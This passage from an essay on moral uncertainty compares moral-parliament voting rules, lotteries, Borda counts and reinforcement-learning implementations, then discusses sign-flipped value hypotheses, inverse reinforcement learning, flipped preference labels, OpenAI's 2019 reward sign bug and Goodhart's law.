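Under plurality voting, each delegate has one vote and the option with the most votes wins. A hypothesis with 51 of 100 delegates can then ignore the other 49. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, which has four steps:

1. Each hypothesis gets delegates in proportion to its credence, such as 60 and 40 for credences of 60% and 40%.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can propose new options, trade votes on one motion for votes on another, or agree to support a compromise.
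3. Each delegate votes for one option on each motion.
4. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

The last step gives a small party something to trade. Suppose the two hypotheses' favourite options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third option is worth (0.7, 0.7). If 60 delegates vote for the first option and 40 for the second, the lottery is worth 0.6 to the larger party and 0.4 to the smaller. Both do better if all 100 vote for the third option. Under plurality voting, the larger party would have no reason to agree, since it could vote for its own favourite and get 1.

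If the delegates don't negotiate, the result is the random dictator point. Newberry and Ord avoid the term "random dictator" because a delegate in their parliament may have agreed to vote for a compromise.

### A lottery that nobody holds

In both Bostrom's version and Newberry and Ord's, the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide the outcome, but the agent then takes the option with the most votes. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord stipulate that the imaginary delegates don't. They want the lottery's incentive to compromise without the risk that the agent acts on an option with hardly any support.

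The pretence is harmless when the delegates all agree to vote the same way, which they can do by trading votes across issues. Suppose the person in Bostrom's example has ten issues to settle, and egoism and utilitarianism disagree on all of them. Nine are worth 1 each on both hypotheses, and the tenth is worth 0.5 on egoism and 10 on utilitarianism. Without a deal, the egoists have a 90% chance of winning each vote. The utilitarians offer to support them on the nine issues in return for their support on the tenth. In expectation, the egoists gain 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 and lose 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while the utilitarians lose 0.9 and gain 9. Every vote is then unanimous, so the agent does what the delegates agreed.

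A partial deal can still leave the smaller party with nothing. In the example with three options, suppose the parties have 80 and 20 delegates. The lottery between their favourites is worth 0.8 to the larger party and 0.2 to the smaller, so the larger party won't accept the third option, which is worth a certain 0.7. But the parties could agree that 20 delegates from each will vote for the third option. The lottery would then be worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 to the larger party and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to the smaller, which is better for both. However, the agent never holds the lottery. It picks the option with the most votes, which is the larger party's favourite by 60 to 40, so the smaller party gets 0.

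If two hypotheses are strictly antagonistic, their delegates can't make any deal, so the votes match the credences. A hypothesis with 51% credence therefore wins every vote. A weighted sum gives the same result when the hypotheses are exact opposites on a common scale. If the agent instead used a lottery weighted by credence, the other hypothesis would win 49% of the time.

Newberry and Ord also hope that a parliament will find options that a weighted sum misses. Given two options that are each excellent on one theory and "barely conscionable" on the other, they suggest that anything reasonably good on both would be more appropriate, even if it lies below the line between the two favourites. Their voting rule makes this outcome unlikely. Suppose each side's favourite is worth 10 on its own theory and 1 on the other, and a moderate option is worth 5 on both. With equal credences, each side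 expects 5.5 from the lottery between the favourites, so neither would vote for the moderate option. The parliament would choose it only if the delegates were more risk-averse than their theories imply, or if the voting rule were different.

### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate their approach with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has some credence in each of four moral views.

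| View | Credence | What she may order |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only humans count | 40% | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs count, clams hardly at all | 30% | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare: pigs and clams both count | 10% | Lentil curry |
| No Pork: eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or lentil curry |

If Kira follows her favourite theory, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being so. Newberry and Ord think a weighted sum would probably favour the curry, because much more is at stake for pigs and clams than for Kira. They expect her parliament to choose the curry too, since it is the only dish no delegate would strongly object to.

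That prediction is doubtful, because the parliament has no common scale on which Human Welfare's objection to the curry counts as mild. Human Welfare ranks the curry last, so its 40 delegates would lose from any deal that made the curry certain, but they might agree to the linguine. Suppose Human Welfare values the pie at 1, the linguine at 0.9 and the curry at 0. If the No Pork delegates vote for linguine, the votes without a deal are 40 for the pie, 50 for the linguine and 10 for the curry, which is worth 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85 to Human Welfare. A unanimous vote for linguine is worth 0.9. It is also better for Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork, and for Animal Welfare if it ranks the pie sufficiently below the linguine.

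The parliament is more likely to choose the curry if it also has other issues to decide. The Human Welfare delegates could then concede the choice of dinner in return for support on an issue that matters more to human welfare.

The pretend lottery could even leave Kira with the pie. Suppose the delegates make no deal and the No Pork delegates vote for the curry. The pie gets 40 votes, and the linguine and the curry get 30 each. In a lottery, the pie's opponents have no reason to avoid splitting their votes, since the pie's chance is 40% either way. But Kira takes the option with the most votes, so she eats a dish that 60 of her 100 delegates consider impermissible.

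### When the delegates have something to trade

Kaczmarek and colleagues use a similar lottery to extend their Moral Marketplace Theory to options that an agent can't divide. Each hypothesis's representative has a chance of winning equal to the agent's credence in that hypothesis. Before the draw, representatives can make contracts about what they will do if they win.

In the example Mining Safari, a flood has trapped 10 giraffes in Shaft A and 20 canaries in Shaft B. The agent can save all the animals in one shaft by blocking it, but the animals in the other will then drown. If the agent partly blocks both, debris will kill all the animals. If it blocks neither, some giraffes and some canaries will survive. The agent has equal credence in two views, which in this example are Peter Singer's utilitarianism, which counts a canary's life as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's hierarchical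 view, which counts it a quarter as much.

| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Without a contract, the winner of the draw would block its preferred shaft. The expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 for Singer's representative and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 for Kagan's. If they agree to leave both shafts open whoever wins, they get 16 and 8, so both gain. (The story says that 6 giraffes and 12 canaries would survive, which comes to 18 and 9 rather than 16 and 8, but the option is a compromise on either count.)

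The two representatives can agree even if the agent's credences in their views are unequal. With the figures in the table, Singer's representative prefers blocking neither shaft to the lottery if the agent's credence in Singer's view is below 60%, and Kagan's does if it is above 40%. Between 40% and 60%, both would therefore agree to block neither shaft.

In Trolley, a runaway trolley is about to kill two strangers. The agent can stop it by pushing George, a man with a heavy backpack, onto the track, but this will kill George. The agent has 10% credence in a theory that requires the push and 90% in one that forbids it. One representative wants the chance of a push to be as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible, so they have nothing to trade. The lottery leaves a 10% chance that the agent kills George.

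A halfway option wouldn't necessarily help. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine dangling George's legs over the track, so that he survives and the trolley stops after killing only one of the strangers. This would still violate George's rights, and the theory that forbids the push has no category of partial violation, so the option wouldn't be a concession to it. Adding a second issue might help more. If the agent also had money to give away, the representative who favours the push could give up its ticket in return for a say over the donation, much as each of Jenny's two theories prevailed on the issue to which it gave more weight.

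### Should an agent draw lots over George?

Many people find it absurd that what an agent may do given its moral uncertainty could depend on a random draw. As Kaczmarek and colleagues state the objection, a draw that happens to favour the push can't make it appropriate to kill George when the agent is 90% confident that doing so is gravely wrong. One of the three authors finds randomising plausible in Trolley, while another finds it "wildly unattractive".

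Choosing by a lottery that gives each theory a chance equal to its credence becomes riskier as an agent makes more decisions. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) describe an agent that has 0.1% credence in a theory hostile to all technology and access to a button that would shut down the internet forever. With a separate draw for each decision, the agent has a one in a thousand chance of pressing the button each time, and after 693 draws it is more likely than not to have pressed it. Drawing once for a lifetime of decisions would limit the danger, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that different teams may deploy many such agents, each with its own draw, and that every change in an agent's credences might require another draw.

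The other delegates could persuade those who oppose technology to leave the button alone, but they would have to offer something in return. In Ecoffet and Lehman's example, a theory with 60% credence assigns 100 to its favourite action and −10,000 to pressing the button. Replacing a 0.1% chance of the button with the same chance of the favourite is therefore worth about 10 points to its delegates. They would concede up to that much even if the lottery were pretend, as long as they believed it was real. A pretend lottery therefore removes the catastrophe but still gives the improbable theory its bargaining power.

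Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a version of their theory that doesn't randomise. If the representatives agree on one course of action whoever wins the draw, the agent follows it, as in Mining Safari. If they don't, the agent takes the option the draw is most likely to select, which in Trolley means leaving George alone. If several options tie for most likely, the agent may take any of them. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend this departure from their own model by arguing that a theory of moral uncertainty should recommend a definite plan, which a lottery doesn't.

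This is essentially Bostrom's pretend lottery, and it treats minorities the same way. An agent that faced ten cases like Trolley, one at a time, would never push anyone, whereas the real lottery would lead it to push once on average. How a minority is treated also depends on whether the resources can be divided. With 60% credence in the theory that favours deworming, Jane would give soup kitchens 40% of her fortune. If her fortune were a single painting that she had to give away whole, the soup kitchens would get nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open which version of their theory is better.

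### Ballots that cancel

Lotteries and negotiation both require delegates to know how strongly their theories favour one option over another, but some theories only rank options. In 2016, MacAskill proposed using a voting rule called the Borda count for these theories. Each delegate ranks the options and gives each one a point for every option ranked below it. The option with the most points wins.

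If one delegate's ranking is the exact reverse of another's, their ballots cancel out. With three options, the first delegate gives them 2, 1 and 0 points and the second gives them 0, 1 and 2, so each option gets 2 points in total. The same happens with any number of options, because an option ranked one place higher on one ballot is ranked one place lower on the other.

*Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) sets out four axioms that the economist Peyton Young used to characterise the Borda rule in 1974. Neutrality means that the names of the options don't matter, and faithfulness means that if there is only one voter, the group's ranking is that voter's ranking. Consistency means that if two separate groups both rank one option at least as high as another, the combined group does too, and it ranks that option strictly higher if either group does. Cancellation requires the group to be indifferent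 between all the options if every pairwise contest is a tie.

The axioms determine what happens when 55 delegates have one ranking and 45 have its reverse. Each of the 45 can be paired with one of the 55, and by cancellation these 90 delegates are collectively indifferent. The remaining ten all have the majority's ranking, so by faithfulness and consistency the whole parliament adopts it. The Borda count therefore gives a 55% majority complete control over a minority with the reverse ranking, as plurality voting does.

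But opposite rankings don't imply strict antagonism, as the cake example showed. In Mining Safari, Singer's view ranks blocking B first, blocking neither second and blocking A third. Kagan's view reverses this order. At equal credences, the Borda count ties all three, although blocking neither is a compromise. Adding the option of partly blocking both shafts doesn't break the tie, since both views rank it last. If blocking neither were worth only 11 and 5.5, both views would prefer an even lottery between the two shafts, but the ballots would be identical, so a rule that uses only the rankings can't distinguish these cases. The Borda count also ties the three options in Procreation at equal credences.

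Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result of a Borda count. Suppose the agent could block Shaft B carelessly, so that one canary drowns. Both views rank this below blocking B properly, but Singer's ranks it second and Kagan's ranks it last. If we leave aside partly blocking both, blocking B now wins with 3 + 1 = 4 points, while blocking A and blocking neither, which were tied with it before, get 3 each.

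The table compares the rules in Mining Safari, with 55% credence in Singer's view, and in Trolley, with 90% credence in the theory that forbids the push.

| Rule | Mining Safari | Trolley |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality without negotiation | Block B | Don't push |
| Borda count | Block B | Don't push |
| Real lottery without negotiation | 55% block B, 45% block A | 10% chance of a push |
| Negotiation with a real lottery | Block neither | 10% chance of a push |
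| Negotiation with a pretend lottery | Block neither | Don't push |

Newberry and Ord show that several other rules for moral uncertainty can be described as parliaments. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power. The rule that favoured Kira's linguine is approval voting, in which delegates vote for every option they consider permissible. The weighted sum is range voting, in which they give each option a score. The last two descriptions hold only if the delegates vote honestly and make no deals.

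### Stakes and cycles

Even delegates who know their own utilities can't always make their strength of feeling count. A commenter in the LessWrong thread describes a parliament with a single choice between two options, A and B. According to one theory, A is vastly worse than B, but according to a slightly more probable theory, A is a tiny bit better. The second theory's delegates won't need support on any other vote, so they vote for A and win. The commenter finds this result terrible and suggests that the parliament should consider how strongly the delegates feel.

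Others in the thread propose having the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions the agent will face, or giving them dummy bills to vote on that the agent will never carry out. Either would give the first theory's delegates something to offer in return for B. But the dummy bills would then affect a real choice, so the result would depend on which ones the agent happened to invent.

A parliament's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If the agent faces the options in pairs, two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. Delegates would find it hard to resolve the cycle by negotiating, because a choice between two options leaves no room for compromise.

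They think the defect is closely linked to the parliament's resistance to fanaticism. A theory can't gain delegates by claiming enormous stakes, so a parliament that settles issues separately faces the small-worlds problem. Newberry and Ord recommend convening the parliament when common sense suggests it, for choices with serious moral stakes and fairly clear options. Gustafsson argues that the Borda count and variance normalisation share the flaw that led him to abandon My Favourite Theory.

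### Parliaments in software

Ecoffet and Lehman built an early working version of such a parliament. They trained agents on small grids containing versions of the trolley problem, with utilitarianism and a deontological theory sharing control. Under one of their rules, Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions over the course of an episode. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The rule is named after Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and is different from the Nash bargaining solution.

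In the simplest grid, the agent could divert a trolley from X people onto one person. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence prevailed however large X was, because each theory's delegate did best to use its whole vote budget on the only decision. When each episode contained two trolley problems and the delegates didn't know the size of the second in advance, they saved some votes if the first was minor, so the stakes began to affect the result.

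A second grid offered a middle way.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing and let it hit X people | −X | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts, the agent under Nash voting always took the action favoured by the theory with more credence and never diverted the trolley. Diverting it is a compromise option whenever X is above about 2.3. If X is 10, both theories rank it above a lottery between their favourites for any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and 89%. Delegates negotiating under proportional chances voting would therefore all have supported it over that range. In Nash voting, the action with the most votes wins outright, so the theory with more credence can secure its favourite without compromising. The agent did sometimes divert the trolley when Ecoffet and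 Lehman trained each theory without information about which opponent it faced.

Their other rule, variance voting, uses the theories' actual values, normalised by their average variance over the situations the agent encounters, rather than votes the theories choose. It chose the middle way when the credences were fairly close, and it responded to the number of people at risk even in a single decision. But adding a "doomsday" action, worth −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, made the agent much more likely to do nothing about the trolley, even though it never took the new action. The addition distorted the normalisation, as the migraine proposal did in Abdullah's case, but did not affect Nash voting.

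These results come from one training run per variant, on grids with two theories and values of X from 1 to 10. Nash voting was often unstable. The results show clearly how the two rules differ, but not how either would behave in a realistic setting. Ecoffet and Lehman also wonder whether theories under Nash voting might learn to create crises that exhaust their opponents' budgets, though they didn't test this.

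Ecoffet and Lehman found that giving each theory a voting budget equal to its credence can make the outcome depend on how the agent divides up theories. Suppose casting v votes uses v² of that budget. At 60% credence, utilitarianism can cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes, and at 40%, deontology can cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63. If the agent splits deontology into two versions with 20% credence each, they can cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes between them and win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards.

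Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* applies the idea to charity. Users choose how many delegates each worldview gets, and the tool divides a budget among 19 hypothetical projects. Each worldview is a set of ratings for questions such as how much animals and future people matter and how much risk is acceptable. The tool compares these ratings with each project's likely effects to calculate how strongly the worldview supports it. Users can then choose between several ways of combining the results.

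The researchers modelled a parliament on a 2019 survey of the effective altruism community, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. About two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of some kind, and a quarter of those were negative utilitarians. The parliament considered nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

| Method | What it funded |
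|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Preventing catastrophes |
| Weighted sum | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A mix of projects from different areas |
| Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest mix |

The delegates and projects were the same in every row, so the differences come only from the method. Part of the spread in the last two rows came from an assumption of diminishing returns, but Rethink Priorities reports the same general pattern without it. The results also depended on factual assumptions about the projects. In a parliament that represented all the worldviews equally, a campaign to raise awareness of existential threats did poorly until the researchers multiplied its assumed scale by ten. It then did well under the weighted sum and Nash bargaining, but still not under approval voting.

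The tool is less informative about opposed delegates than about delegates with different priorities. Every project is an attempt to do good, so the worldviews mostly compete for a budget, as the theories in Torn Up do. Rethink Priorities also acknowledges that the model may not fit deontologists, who may care more about what is permissible than about how much value a project produces.

Some recent systems use arguments instead of votes. Szabo and Modgil propose structured dialogue between moral views as a next step for their own method. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner based on "hypothetical retrospection", in which an agent imagines looking back on its decision from each possible outcome. An outcome of plan A counts against plan B if a moral theory judges both that outcome and plan A's prospects to be better. The planner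 weights each objection by the probability of the outcome it applies to, adds up the objections to each plan, and picks the plan with the lowest total. It considers only plans without randomisation, partly because Kolker and colleagues think randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

The planner ranks theories by priority, with ties allowed, and doesn't use credences. If two exactly opposed theories have equal priority and two plans have certain outcomes, each plan faces one objection and the plans tie, as they would under the Borda count with two opposite ballots. If one theory has higher priority, its ranking of the plans decides the result.

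Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. New supplies will arrive in 200 minutes. Every ten minutes, Hal has a 60% chance of dying if he has no insulin, and Carla has a 10% chance if he takes hers. One theory counted only Hal's welfare and the other only Carla's. When the theories had equal priority, the planner chose stealing, which the researchers consider intuitive because Hal is in greater danger. It still chose stealing when they added a third theory that forbade it, although total objections rose from 0.109 to 0.237. But when Carla's theory had priority over Hal's, the planner rejected any risk to her, so Hal had to wait for the delivery, with less than a one in 90 million chance of surviving until then.

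## How should a sign-flipped candidate be treated?

A sign-flipped candidate is a hypothesis whose utility function is the negative of another candidate's, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Hardly anyone believes the exact negative of a familiar moral theory. The negative of total utilitarianism, for example, ranks a world of agony above a world of happiness. Such candidates usually come from the method an agent uses to work out what is valuable, so the right way to treat one depends partly on how it arose.

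### Two readings of the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Because people make mistakes, an observer has to infer both what the person wants and how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent what the person wants by a reward function R. They represent how the person pursues it by a "planner" P, which includes all the person's biases and turns any reward function into behaviour, so the person's behaviour is P(R).

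Suppose a woman takes an umbrella whenever it looks like rain. She may want to stay dry and plan sensibly. But she may also want to get wet and be so bad at planning that she always does the opposite of what would help. To make the second reading precise, let −P be the planner that treats any reward function as P treats its negative, so that (−P)(R) = P(−R). Then

(−P)(−R) = P(−(−R)) = P(R).

Both readings predict the same behaviour in every situation, including her answer if someone asks whether she likes getting wet. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows everything the person would ever do, so more observation can't help.

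Preferring the simpler reading would do little to help the observer choose, because the two readings are about equally simple in any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Flipping both signs adds very little to a program, and flipping them again restores the original, so neither reading needs a much longer program than the other.

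A small difference in length could still matter. If an agent halves its credence for each extra bit of program and the flipped reading is three bits longer, the agent gives the flipped reading one eighth the credence of the other. But another language might make the flipped reading the shorter one. Observing the woman will never change the ratio, because both readings predict the same observations.

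Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that some absurd readings are simpler than any sensible one. One such reading is that the woman wants nothing and follows a fixed rule about umbrellas. They describe this argument as mostly qualitative, but the result about the sign-flipped candidate doesn't depend on it. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how rational they are, which can't come from observation alone.

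Even the assumption that a person is rational may not settle the sign. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging his hand by his confidence. The two goals are exact negatives in this situation, and calling is rational for either one if Alice holds the matching belief about Bob's cards.

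An observer who could inspect Alice's reasoning might be able to tell which of two versions she is using. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the observer must also know what the parts of her reasoning stand for, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

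### Flipped labels

Developers train many language models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe reversed labels as "ubiquitous" in such data. In their model, a person first forms a preference, and outside factors may then reverse the recorded label, with a probability that varies from pair to pair.

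A simpler version, in which every label is equally likely to be reversed, is as ambiguous as the umbrella example. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time and 20% of labels are reversed. A then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. A also wins 74% if people prefer it only 10% of the time and 80% of labels are reversed. To choose between these explanations, developers have to assume that most labels are correct.

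Given that assumption, they can correct for reversed labels quite well. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models on randomly reversed labels and compared each with a model trained by a standard method on clean labels. The standard method had a win rate of 45.9% when 10% of labels were reversed and 34.5% when 30% were. A method that gives less weight to suspect pairs had a win rate between 53.4% and 55.1%. But no such method could detect that every label had been reversed, since the labels would still agree with one another.

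### The 2019 sign error

An agent can also pursue the negative of a goal by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers were training a language model to continue text in ways that people rated highly when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. The same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty on unnatural language, so the model optimized for low ratings while still writing naturally. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text.

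The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The paper calls the result "maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop the training, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

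Nobody had any credence that people wanted explicit text, so better credences would not have prevented the error. Accurate ratings even made things worse, because they showed the model exactly what to produce.

### An example with three hypotheses

When an agent gives credence to both u and −u, a third hypothesis, v, may be the one that benefits. Suppose the agent has one unit of effort, which it can divide among raising u, lowering u and serving v. Let x be the effort it spends on u, counted as negative if it lowers u, and let y be the effort it spends on v, so that |x| + y is at most 1. An option is worth x under u, −x under −u and y under v. The agent has 40% credence in u, 30% in −u and 30% in v.

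The weighted sum is 0.4x − 0.3x + 0.3y = 0.1x + 0.3y, so the agent spends all its effort on v. If it drops −u and rescales its other credences to 4/7 and 3/7, the sum becomes about 0.57x + 0.43y, and it spends all its effort on u instead, though it has learned nothing about v. If its credences in u and v stay in a 4-to-3 ratio, it chooses v whenever its credence in −u is above 12.5%.

Removing −u changes the log mix's choice less. If each hypothesis's zero is set at its worst available option, the gains are 1 + x, 1 − x and y, and the log mix is highest at x = 0 and y = 1. Without −u, the agent maximises 4/7 log(1 + x) + 3/7 log y, which gives x = 1/7, or about 0.14.

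That small change depends on where the zero is set. The worst available option for u is x = −1, which is best only under −u. If the agent drops −u but keeps this zero, u already has a gain of 1 when the agent does nothing for it, so further gains count for less. If the agent instead sets the zero at u's worst option on the new Pareto frontier, the zero moves to x = 0 and u's share rises to 57%.

| Rule | With −u | Without −u |
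|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | x = 0, y = 1 | x = 1, y = 0 |
| Log mix, worst available option as zero | x = 0, y = 1 | x = 0.14, y = 0.86 |
| Log mix, worst frontier option as zero | x = 0, y = 1 | x = 0.57, y = 0.43 |
| Proportional shares without waste | x = 0.1, y = 0.9 | x = 0.57, y = 0.43 |
| Lottery weighted by credence (average) | x = 0.1, y = 0.3 | x = 0.57, y = 0.43 |
| My favourite theory | x = 1, y = 0 | x = 1, y = 0 |

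In the fourth row, each hypothesis's representative starts with a share of the effort equal to its credence. The representatives of u and −u would spend 0.4 and 0.3 pulling in opposite directions, for a net effect of 0.1. The other 0.6 cancels out, so the agent can give it to v without making u's or −u's representative worse off.

Repledge.com planned to redirect opposed election donations in the same way, and *Getting money out of politics and into charity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a similar platform. The donors would have a reason to take part, since they would presumably like the charities. In the three-hypothesis example, by contrast, u and −u are indifferent to v, so their representatives would neither gain nor lose by releasing the wasted effort.

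Adding −u doesn't always benefit a third hypothesis, as the last two rows show. In a lottery, it lowers v's chance from 43% to 30%, because only one hypothesis can win and so opposites can't cancel. The "my favourite theory" rule ignores −u as long as u remains the favourite. A third hypothesis gains under rules that let opposites cancel or that avoid wasted effort.

### Keeping it at its credence

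The simplest treatment is to give a sign-flipped candidate no special status. Armstrong's argument against taking the minimum, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, supports this, since any good reason to distrust a candidate can be accounted for by lowering its credence.

This treatment assumes that the credences reflect evidence. It goes wrong if they come from how the agent drew up its list, because the agent's choice then depends on which sign-flipped hypotheses it happened to think of. Suppose the agent adds −u only because flipping a sign is easy, and ends up with 49.5% credence in u, 49.5% in −u and 1% in v. The weighted sum is then 0.01y, so v alone determines the agent's choice, despite having only 1% credence. If the agent had also listed −v with the same credence as v, the sum would be zero for every option.

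It would also let people manipulate the agent. Someone who wanted the agent to serve v would only have to persuade it that −u was a serious possibility, without making a case for v.

A more cautious rule doesn't solve this problem. If the agent maximises the lowest of x, −x and y, it sets x to 0, and the lowest value is then 0 whatever y is, so the agent has no reason to pursue either u or v. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that helps to explain this. If a system knows nothing about the correct reward function, then whatever it does, its loss on some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss. With u and −u, doing nothing loses exactly half, because the agent loses 1 whichever is right, compared with 2 if it goes all the way in the wrong direction.

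### Lowering its credence

Armstrong argues that some candidates are mathematically possible but make no sense as human values. *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) considers an agent that has a proxy, m, for the true goal and knows only that the proxy may be wrong. If the error is w, the true goal is m + w. If the agent thinks an error of −w is just as likely, then m − w is an equally good candidate. The two average out to m, so the agent maximises the proxy as if it had no doubts. If the proxy is the same for every option, and so contains no information, the two candidates are exact negatives.

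His example is a nail factory that counts straight pieces of metal as a proxy for nails. Suppose it normally makes ten pieces, all nails, and a powerful system maximising the proxy would make a thousand pieces, only one of them a nail. The mirror image of "nails" is twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. Its value would rise from 10 to 1,999 under the powerful system. Nobody thinks the factory's owners might really want to maximise this quantity.

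People who worry about Goodhart's law usually believe that maximising a proxy will make things worse than some ordinary default policy would, not just that the proxy can be wrong. Nails fit this belief because they fall from ten to one. If a candidate fits, its mirror image can't. The mirror image is twice the proxy minus the candidate, so it rises when the proxy rises and the candidate falls. If the agent holds this belief, the two no longer cancel, and it stops maximising the proxy blindly.

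A commenter objects that this belief rules out very little. It compares the default with only one way of maximising the proxy, and the agent may find a different policy that scores almost as well on the proxy and is just as bad for the true goal. Another commenter asks how a system that knows only the proxy could estimate the error. Both objections seem right. The belief removes the symmetry between a candidate and its mirror image, but it doesn't identify the true goal.

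In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong returns to the asymmetry. He argues that once the proxy is fixed, the true goal and its mirror image are almost equally hard to define, so complexity can't explain why people worry about one and not the other. He concludes that they must know something specific about human values. Some commenters reply that the comparison is unfair because the mirror image contains the proxy by construction. One compares constructing it this way to a marksman drawing the bullseye after shooting.

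Armstrong also gives a case in which the unusual pattern makes sense. If total utilitarians use the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy, total welfare may rise faster than the proxy as they maximise the proxy. A rule that discounted every candidate with this pattern would count against total utilitarianism, which is an intelligible view.

The most useful evidence against an exact negative is that people generally do what they value and say what they mean. An agent that is 95% confident that this is true of the woman with the umbrella can give at most 5% credence to the hypothesis that she secretly wants to get wet. In the three-hypothesis example, 5% credence in −u would be too little for v to determine the agent's choice.

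The assumption fails when people act against their own values. A smoker who wants to quit buys a packet every day, and an observer who assumes that smokers do what they value will conclude that this one wants to keep smoking. The sign is then wrong for that one goal, even if the assumption holds for nearly everything else the smoker does. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, failing to achieve a goal that was within reach doesn't show that the person wanted to fail.

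### Excluding it

An agent could also remove −u from the list. In the three-hypothesis example, this restores control to u under the weighted sum. Removing −u is reasonable if it is there only because a program tried both signs, since the agent then has no argument in its favor to answer. The agent loses nothing by dropping −u unless −u is right, in which case a credence of zero would prevent the agent from ever finding out.

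Excluding a hypothesis simply because it opposes another is much harder to justify. Suppose Jane can fund only fertility or contraception, which makes total utilitarianism and anti-natalism strictly antagonistic. Under a rule against negatives, she must drop one of them, but the rule doesn't determine which, since supporters of each view would call the other the flipped hypothesis. To exclude anti-natalism, Jane has to beg the question by assuming that creating happy people is good, which anti-natalists deny.

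If she were wrong to exclude anti-natalism, the consequences would also be serious. With the malaria nets available and equal credences, the weighted sum selects the nets. With anti-natalism excluded, she gives everything to fertility, the worst option by anti-natalist standards.

Once the nets are an option, the two theories are no longer exact opposites. This suggests a partial test for whether a candidate was made by flipping the sign of another theory. A sign-flipped candidate disagrees with the original about everything, while a view that people hold for its own reasons will usually agree with its opponent about something. The test requires a wide range of options, because when there are only two, any disagreement looks like exact opposition.

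Even a candidate that passes as an exact negative might have independent support, however unlikely that seems. Jane should ask what reasons there are for it, besides the fact that someone could write it down, and give it the credence those reasons justify. If there are none, its credence should be so low that it would have almost no influence, and excluding it is mainly a shortcut.

### Setting the dispute aside

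If an agent can't decide between u and −u, it could try neither to raise nor to lower u, and act only on what its other hypotheses share. In the three-hypothesis example, it would set x to 0 and put all its resources into v, as the weighted sum does. This is appealing when the evidence for u and −u is about equal. A charity whose trustees disagree about whether population growth is good might reasonably spend its money on pain relief.

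The rule assumes that the opposed hypotheses have nearly equal credence. Suppose the credences are 90% in u, 1% in −u and 9% in v. The weighted sum is 0.89x + 0.09y, which strongly favours u, yet an agent that set every dispute aside would put everything into v. Every hypothesis has a negative, so an agent that applied the rule to every negative it could think of would have no hypothesis left to act on.

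The rule also requires the remaining hypotheses to agree on something. If v splits into two views that favour different causes, they may agree only that the agent shouldn't waste its effort. And if u would fall without the agent's help, leaving u alone favours −u.

### Waiting to learn more

Rohin Shah's advice that Armstrong's robot should gather information before acting is more persuasive when the candidates include exact opposites. In the three-hypothesis example, the agent expects 0.3 from its best option but would get 1 if it knew which hypothesis was right, so it should be willing to give up as much as 70% of the achievable value to find out. Without −u, its best option would be worth 0.57, and it should give up at most 43%.

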